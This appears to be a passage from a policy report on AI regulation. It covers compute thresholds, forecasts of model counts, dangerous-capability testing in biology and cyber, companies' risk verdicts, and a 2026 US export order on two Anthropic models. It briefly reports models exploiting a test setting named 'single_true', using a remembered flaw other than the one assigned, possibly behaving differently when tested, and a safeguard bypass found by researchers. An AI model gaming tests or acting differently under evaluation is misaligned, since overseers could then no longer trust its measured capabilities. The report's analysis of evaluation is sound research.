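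Heim and Koessler answer that improvements after pre-training have limits. They cite estimates that these improvements help a model about as much as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute, and they doubt that a small model could use them to skip several generations. They suggest that regulators set the threshold ten times lower as a buffer. The estimates predate reasoning models, but GPT-5's tenfold saving falls within their range.

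### Specialised biological models

Some biology models are specialized tools, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Heim and Koessler report that such tools generally need about a hundredth as much training compute as general-purpose models. Epoch AI looked for biology models trained with 10^25 FLOP and found none. A general compute threshold therefore exempts practically all biology models.

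At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, which helps explain their doubts about a separate, lower threshold for these tools. They think such a threshold could make sense for language models trained on biological sequences, though there is little research on how those models improve with compute.

This gap is probably less alarming than it sounds. A tool that predicts protein shapes mostly helps people who already know what to do with a protein, whereas much of the worry about chatbots is that they could guide people who don't. But someone could use the two together.

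### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose a model needs 10^26 FLOP today to acquire some dangerous skill. The table applies the estimates above.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After three years | Time until the skill needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |
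| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The last row cannot hold for long. A single Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 4.6 × 10^20 operations in two and a half weeks, and it is hard to believe that three years of progress could let one old chip train a frontier model in that time. But even in the slowest row, the compute needed to train a model with the skill falls below the European threshold in about two years. In all four rows, models with the skill start to fall below the American threshold immediately.

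Training cost falls even faster than the compute required, because chips improve too. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million. They report that compute per dollar doubles about every 2.1 years, so it grows 2.7 times in three years. After those three years, training a model with the skill would cost about $1 million if the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year, or about $120,000 if it falls by a factor of 6.

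Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. Epoch AI also estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If that growth continued, the largest run in early 2028 would take about 4.5 × 10^28 FLOP, or 450 times the American threshold, and the threshold, which once marked the frontier, would cover models far behind it.

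A general model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2029 should be able to do whatever a 10^26 FLOP model can do today, and it may be more dangerous. This weakens the claim that an old threshold automatically becomes overbroad, though it can still become overbroad in several ways.

A developer may use training compute for something unrelated to weapons. Three of the 33 models that Epoch lists above 10^25 FLOP are video generators. As computing gets cheaper, more such models will cross that threshold.

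The legislature may also have set the threshold well below the compute at which models become dangerous, to be safe. Suppose a dangerous skill needs 10^28 FLOP of training compute today, and this requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year. It would reach 3.7 × 10^26 after three years and the 10^26 threshold after a little over four. Until then, every general model trained with an amount of compute between the threshold and the falling requirement has to comply even though it lacks the skill, and cheaper computing increases the number of such models. After that, the rule begins to miss models that have the skill.

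Finally, a skill may stop being much of a threat because defenders have adapted to it. Heim and Koessler give this as a reason to lower a threshold more slowly than efficiency gains alone would suggest, or even to raise it. A skill may also stop being much of a threat because anyone can already get it from a free model, which is how the Commerce Department justified exempting models trained with less than 10^26 operations from the AI Diffusion Rule.

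A fixed compute threshold can become both too broad and too narrow over time, much as the encryption limit did. In 2029, a rule set at 10^26 operations could cover dozens of video generators and customer-service models from companies far behind the frontier, yet exempt a small model distilled to find software flaws.

### How many models are above the thresholds

Nobody has a reliable count of the models above a given compute threshold. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP. Epoch puts only two, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, above 10^26. Its figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 is "speculative". Another 22 models are probably below 10^25, but Epoch can't rule out that they reached it.

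Outsiders can verify little about training compute, and Epoch rates only nine of the list's 33 estimates as high-precision. When a company publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch infers a language model's training compute from its test scores. In trials on models with known compute, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold, but the method's estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, above it. Epoch does not use the method for reasoning models because their scores depend too much on the computation they do when used.

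GPT-4.5's legal status would depend on which estimate of its training compute one believed. Epoch's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If tmychow is right that it used ten times as much as GPT-4, then it took about 2.1 × 10^26, based on Epoch's figure for GPT-4. A forum post, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, implies between 3 and 6 × 10^26. Only the first estimate is below the American threshold. If it is right, GPT-5 was probably below the threshold too.

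Developers know how much compute they used to train a model, so a law can still work if they report it honestly. The public has a harder time judging whether the law covers the right models. As of November 2026, Epoch's list included no model released that year. No public estimate of training compute appears to exist for Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 or OpenAI's Astra, so the public can only presume that the models the government worried about most in 2026 were above 10^26 operations.

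No current count is available, so this report has to rely on forecasts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, estimates how much compute the industry will use for training and how developers will divide it between large and small runs. The table gives its median forecasts for the cumulative number of models, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Threshold | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
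|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI makes a similar forecast but starts from investment in the largest training run. It expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in a cautious scenario and 80 in an aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The two forecasts agree well for the end of 2026, but both use Epoch's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. Both leave out most fine-tuned versions of existing models, which some laws may count separately.

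By 2030, many of the 200 forecast models would be far behind the frontier, and a law that required an audit or a licence for each would apply to far more companies than intended.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Restrictions on a closed model become mostly pointless once an open-weight model matches it, so their usefulness depends on how long that takes. In *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects any ability that appears at the frontier to become "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". It bases this on open models small enough to run on a personal computer.

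The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, estimates that open-weight models trail closed models by four to seven months in cyber skills. That roughly agrees with Katie Moussouris's claim that other models would match Fable and Mythos within months. But the estimate covers only cyber skills, and the lag for biological weapons could well be longer. Coding is easier to train for than laboratory biology because code is plentiful online and a developer can check automatically whether a program works. The estimate also describes how open models have performed on test tasks, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular closed model will have an open equal seven months later. A developer of open models might run short of chips or decide not to publish.

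A lag of seven months is long enough for the compute needed for a dangerous skill to fall below a threshold. If the skill takes 10^26 FLOP when it first appears, seven months later it takes about 5.3 × 10^25 if the requirement falls 3-fold a year, or 3.5 × 10^25 if it falls 6-fold. An open model with the skill could then be below the American threshold, though still above the European one. Some leading open models have used much less compute than this. According to *How to update if pre-training is dead*, the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, both from 2025, each took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. They would be below both thresholds unless post-training added a great deal.

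This is less of a problem for a rule meant to detect a new skill than for one meant to contain it. If a law makes the frontier developer test its model and report a new cyber skill, software makers get perhaps half a year's warning before the skill is freely available. An export control meant to keep the skill from foreigners altogether stops working after the same half-year but continues to burden ordinary customers.

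### Revising the number

Regulators could avoid much of this ageing by changing the threshold. They would first have to decide in which direction.

To keep covering models with the same dangerous skill, regulators would have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. To keep covering only models near the frontier, regulators would have to multiply the threshold by about 4.6 each year, bringing it to nearly 10^28 over the same period. The two results differ by a factor of more than 2,600, so a compromise between them would serve neither purpose. Heim and Koessler call this a regulatory dilemma. They expect the threshold to rise if models just above it prove harmless, and they note that efficiency gains set only the maximum speed at which it might need to fall.

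Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower the compute threshold without new legislation, and requires it to do so when necessary in light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they make a given amount of compute more dangerous. More efficient hardware lets more companies afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP without changing what that model can do, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to spare small firms. Heim and Koessler suspect that the drafters confused the two kinds of efficiency. They also read the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models, as a sign that the threshold should rise with the frontier.

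California's mechanism is weaker. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions each year, beginning by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. A year is also a long time at these rates, and Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to examine the threshold every couple of months.

A threshold could also rise automatically with the largest training run so far, covering every new model that used at least a tenth of that run's compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that this would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with an interval of 7 to 35 for 2028. Such a rule would keep the burden steady and cover the models most likely to show new dangers. But it would exempt each generation of models once the next was large enough, even if no one had learned to control the older generation's dangers.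 Developers would also need to know the size of their rivals' largest run to tell whether the rule applied, and rivals don't always publish it.

In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of fast computers by their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, sales to a group of countries that included China, Russia and India needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for civilian ones. Presidents repeatedly raised the limit as ordinary computers got faster, and in 2002 it reached 190,000.

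The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, criticised these changes several times. In 1998 it found that the 1996 decision had relied on a Stanford University study that had too little evidence that such computers could no longer be controlled. In 2002 it found that the president's report to Congress on the increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS had concentrated on how widely available the faster computers were, and had not fully analysed what foreign armed forces could do with them, although the law required it.

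The auditors had made a more basic objection in December 2000. They judged the system ineffective because a foreign buyer could link many computers below the limit into one system that exceeded it. Raising the limit had kept ordinary business computers free of licences, whereas the 40-bit encryption limit had caught ordinary browsers, but it did nothing about linked machines. AI regulators face much the same problem because distillation and repeated attempts at a task can make models below a compute threshold dangerous. Regulators can keep the threshold narrow by raising it promptly, but they will need another way to find those models.

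## How well tests can identify a dangerous model

Testing is the obvious way to find dangerous models that a compute threshold misses. Today's tests are fairly good at showing that a model can do a particular task. They are much worse at showing how much harm that ability would lead to, and a poor score rarely proves that a model is safe.

### From a threat to a verdict

A developer begins with a threat scenario, which describes who might misuse the model and what obstacles they currently face. It chooses tasks that can safely substitute for the real crime and tries to get the model's best performance on them. Then it judges what the scores mean for real-world harm. The biological tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show how errors can occur at every step.

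In OpenAI's scenario for its High level, a novice wants to make a known pathogen. The company hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up by doing the work and seldom write down. If the main obstacle is something else, such as buying the materials without attracting attention, a model could pass every test and add little to the danger. The tests could also miss a model that helps in a way nobody thought to test for.

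OpenAI cannot ask people to make a pathogen, so it gives the model four sets of questions, mostly about laboratory work that has gone wrong. For three of them, the score to beat is roughly that of an expert at the 80th percentile. For the fourth, a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, it is the score experts would get if their most common answer to each question were counted.

| Test | Mark to beat | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
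|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is included because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a model may well be able to answer a question it refuses. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra misses the mark by 17 points or beats it by 10, depending on how refusals are treated. OpenAI took the cautious reading, counted three of the four tests as passed and classed Astra as High. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks and also tested Astra, left refused questions out of its scores, which is just as defensible and gives different numbers.

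OpenAI describes all its results as a lower bound, since better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more capability than its testers saw. A test also stops being informative once models score about as high as any model is likely to. OpenAI suspects that two of the four tests in the table are close to that point, and it may retire them.

A test can also reveal information about its answers. In a protein test that OpenAI has dropped, the model had to pick the working designs from each group of five without being told how many worked. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred that exactly one did, because a setting in the test software had "single_true" in its name.

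The final judgement, whether a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level in biology, is the hardest to check. A model reaches that level if it could help an expert create a new kind of threat. OpenAI now uses four tests for this and admits that threshold scores were difficult to choose for three of them. It set those scores after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all four thresholds. But one test asks the model to predict mutations in viruses that infect bacteria, which OpenAI acknowledges is not directly relevant to a threat, so a low score on it is only weak evidence about pathogens that infect people.

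Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether a model's knowledge helps people do laboratory work comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Participants worked with a harmless virus on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant items.

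Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with a language model did so (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 percent). The model group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent) and did so about six days sooner, though the difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

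So few people finished that the main comparison could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group would complete the core tasks. At the success rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they pooled the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that using a language model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit from the models of 2025 is most likely, but they may have slightly reduced novices' success or more than doubled it.

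Whether that counts as dangerous depends on the regulator's threshold. In the invented example used earlier to explain capability thresholds, this was a 3.5-fold improvement if there were 200 would-be attackers a year and a 1.5-fold improvement if there were 1,000. The whole interval lies below 3.5, so a regulator with that threshold would probably have cleared these models. A regulator with a threshold of 1.5 could not have told whether the models exceeded it, even after the largest trial of its kind. The comparison is rough because the trial measured separate tasks and left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory.

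The participants' records help explain why models that do well on written tests helped so little. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not recognise such mistakes. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

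These models are now old. The participants began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study from the same year in which novices attempted eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biological weapons. Those with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. In older studies of planning, OpenAI tested 100 people with GPT-4 and found at most a slight benefit that could have been chance, and the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a model. The contrast suggests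 that newer models help novices much more with digital work, though the tasks differed too much for a direct comparison.

The review also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can spot bad answers. Hong and colleagues saw no clear sign of this, but almost everyone in their trial was a beginner, so they could hardly have detected it. If the suggestion is right, a trial on novices underestimates how much a model helps people with some training, who are likelier attackers.

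### Simulated cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are easier to simulate, because a tester can build a network and let the model attack it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview, which also completed a second simulation called "Cooling Tower".

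| Model | Complete attacks on "The Last Ones" | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks on "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts do not measure a success rate precisely. If each attempt is independent, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent, and 6 in 10 with about 26 to 88 percent. The rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, though the later version's success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely. Both versions had the same name, so a verdict on one version may not hold for a later one with the same name.

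The failures on "Cooling Tower" were also easy to misread. AISI designed the test to measure attacks on industrial equipment, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure showed almost nothing about its skill with industrial systems.

These simulations lack defences that real companies have. Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but says it cannot be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

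The results probably understate the model's skill, even though they may overstate the danger to a well-run company. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. A wealthy attacker could pay for more tokens.

AISI's collection of shorter tasks, by contrast, is too easy. Even with a strict limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, though they would take an expert eight hours or more. Once a model solves every task, the test can show that it has passed a certain level, but not by how much.

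### OpenAI's verdict on Astra

Companies have to make decisions before the evidence is complete. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. It had only a few days of preliminary test results and the opinions of experts. It still tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules, because its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

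Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold.

One of OpenAI's tests, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can turn known flaws into attacks on the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. Astra scored 100 percent. OpenAI distrusted the result because Astra may have learned about old flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used one it remembered, from the following year. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

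OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but gave it no hints. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours. This test is much closer to the harm in question than a quiz is, though a laboratory target has no security team defending it.

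The outside evidence is a little less clear. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its defences in place. OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on success against hardened systems, and one of its two conditions requires success against many of them.

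Irregular and OpenAI may have used different targets, allowed different amounts of time or meant different things by "hardened". Astra's successes in OpenAI's own tests are serious enough that OpenAI's verdict seems reasonable. But another company with the same results could have argued that two laboratory targets are not "many" and classed Astra as High. Irregular and SecureBio measured what Astra could do. OpenAI then decided which level it had reached, on advice from a Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders.

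### Anthropic's changing approach

Anthropic made a similar decision in 2025. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave enough help with biological weapons to require them.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less weight on ruling a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had reached the top of many of the specific tests, so Anthropic used a good deal of judgement in concluding that catastrophic risk remained low.

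Anthropic has also changed the wording of CB-2, its threshold for new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks changes to company documents, reports that the old version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. To meet the new one, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and the new wording does look more exact, but it also seems harder for a model to meet. A company that edits its own threshold while its models approach it will attract suspicion. Changing an official threshold would at least require the agreement of someone outside the company.

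Acting on "cannot rule out" makes sense when the safeguards are a small burden compared with the possible harm. As a legal standard, it could become overbroad as models improve, because they pass more tests easily and fewer tests remain that could rule out danger. A regulator could then be unable to rule out danger in almost any new model, including many that would never help an attacker much. A rule that required proof of danger would be too narrow, since the proof might come only from an attack.

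### False alarms and screening in two stages

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose 4 of 200 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. On average, it would flag about 10 safe models and fewer than 4 dangerous ones.

On average, the test flags 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 dangerous models and 196 × 0.05 = 9.8 harmless ones. About 73 percent of the flagged models are therefore false alarms, even though the test classifies about 95 percent of all models correctly.

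Suppose that a compute threshold first removes 180 models, and the 20 that remain include all 4 dangerous ones. The test still flags 3.6 dangerous models, but only 16 × 0.05 = 0.8 harmless ones, so about 18 percent of the flagged models are false alarms. The last column of the table shows the results if the threshold also removes one dangerous model, for instance a small one that a developer distilled from a larger one.

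| | Test all 200 models | Filter keeps all 4 dangerous models | Filter misses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Dangerous models flagged | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Harmless models flagged | 9.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| False alarms among flagged models | 73% | 18% | 24% |
| Dangerous models that escape | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

When the filter works, it removes most of the false alarms without reducing safety. But if it misses one dangerous model, the number of dangerous models that escape more than triples, and a better test can't catch the missed model because it is never tested. Compared with testing every model, the faulty filter saves 180 tests and avoids about nine false alarms, but lets 0.9 more dangerous models escape. For each additional dangerous model that escapes, the regulator therefore avoids about 200 tests and ten false alarms.

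Whether catching one dangerous model justifies ten false alarms depends on what happens to a flagged model. If its developer only has to do a few more weeks of testing, the regulator should test widely, because catching a model that could help kill thousands of people is worth that extra work. If flagging takes a popular model away from its customers, ten false alarms could do a lot of damage, and the case for a filter is much stronger.

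The calculation overstates the filter's benefit by assuming that the test is equally likely to flag any harmless model. Harmless models near the frontier are better at biology and coding than small ones, so they look more dangerous. If the test wrongly flagged 20 percent of the harmless models above the compute threshold, false alarms would rise from 18 to 47 percent of the flagged models, still well below 73 percent.

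Another argument for screening in two stages is that the most informative tests take too much time to run on every model. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues spent a total of more than 20,000 hours in the laboratory. Regulators could perhaps arrange something similar for a handful of models a year, but not for 200. Repeating a quick test on the flagged models would not replace such a trial, because a harmless model that answers virology questions well the first time will do so again. The second test has to measure something different, such as whether people with the model get further than people without it.

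Nobody knows the real values of the 90 and 5 percent assumed in this example. To measure them, researchers would need models that they already knew to be dangerous or harmless. If a company restricts a model and no attack follows, the model may have been harmless or the safeguards may have worked. A regulator therefore can't tune a capability test the way a hospital tunes a blood test, by checking who later turned out to be ill.

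A regulator can reduce the risk that the compute filter misses a dangerous model by testing some of the models below the threshold. Picking them at random would achieve little. Testing 20 of the 180 exempt models would give an 11 percent chance of including the dangerous one and about a 10 percent chance of catching it, and would add roughly one false alarm. It would be better to pick models that show warning signs, such as those that another developer distilled from a flagged model or those that score far higher on public coding tests than their training compute would suggest. The European Commission could designate such a model, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced would not let the Commerce Department lower its threshold to reach one.

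## What the June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models stopped

The Commerce Department's June directive required a licence for foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lasted 18 days, and for the first two weeks no customer anywhere could use either model. Officials and Anthropic still disagree about whether the danger was real.

### From release to return

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They have the same weights but different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defence.

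Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes his demand that Anthropic obtain an "individually-validated license" before exporting the models anywhere or releasing them to any "foreign person", even one inside the United States. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

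Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list and for the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

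| Dates | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Listed American companies and agencies |
| From 1 July | The general public | Approved partners |

Published accounts differ on the timing. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Reuters correctly reports "less than three weeks" in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, carried by The Straits Times, but Bove writes that the model came back after two weeks. The letter of 26 June came two weeks after the order, but *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, puts it one week after.

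As conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and releases for these two models and future ones. Lutnick kept the right to bring the licence back if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report.

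### How an export law came to cover the use of a model

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without the public comment that normally precedes a new regulation. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the bureau had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

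Lutnick cited two authorities. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The second is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

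Both authorities cover exports, and using Fable 5 probably does not involve one. When a customer in Toronto asks the model a question, the answer travels to Canada but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that inside the United States, only a "release" of technology to a foreigner counts as an export. The bureau stated in 2016 that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

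The department could reply that a rival can distil a model by collecting enough of its answers, so access amounts to release. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code, which the rule allows. The comparison is reasonable, but Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way, so the department's worry is plausible.

Three opinions from the Bureau of Industry and Security set out its long-standing view that remote use is not an export. The bureau (2009) advised that a company renting out computing power over the internet ships nothing to the user, and so need not ask about customers' nationality. A 2011 opinion, summarised in Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, allowed foreign staff to maintain cloud servers without treating the customers' data as exported to them. In its *Advisory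 Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the bureau found no basis for requiring a licence when a foreign government used restricted encryption software on an American server. So by 2026, the encryption rules were more lenient about remote use than the order on Fable 5.

The 2009 advice did leave the government some power over services. A provider needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or help certain countries make missiles. The rule doesn't affect ordinary customers, because it applies only to users the provider knows to be dangerous. But as the bureau described it in 2009, the rule did not cover cyberattacks.

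In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access. Mayer Brown's lawyers argue on Mondaq that the bill implies the bureau does not yet have this power. Rozenshtein is somewhat more sympathetic to the government and suggests that an answer containing information needed for a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology. That theory would support restrictions on dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all access, the department would still have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop such answers. The order's legal basis was probably strongest for foreign employees who handled the weights directly, though Rozenshtein points out that some of them might have been needed to fix the problem.

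No court settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. It argued that the department had exceeded its authority, and that the model and its answers were "informational materials", a category that American sanctions law protects for free-speech reasons. Daniel Bernstein had won with a related free-speech argument against the encryption controls. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform". That is a strong claim, since the model had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped the suit after the order was lifted.

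### Why the government acted

Reuters reported that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would employ the models. Bloomberg, which saw the same letter, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be right if he stated the conclusion that the regulation requires without giving the evidence for it.

Both sides agree that Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagree about how serious it was and how Anthropic responded.

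David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks called the weakness grave and said it could make a cyber weapon work. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls reluctantly after the company refused. Axios reports that the administration similarly complained that Anthropic had failed to take the warning seriously. Bove cites a Politico report that the government had asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

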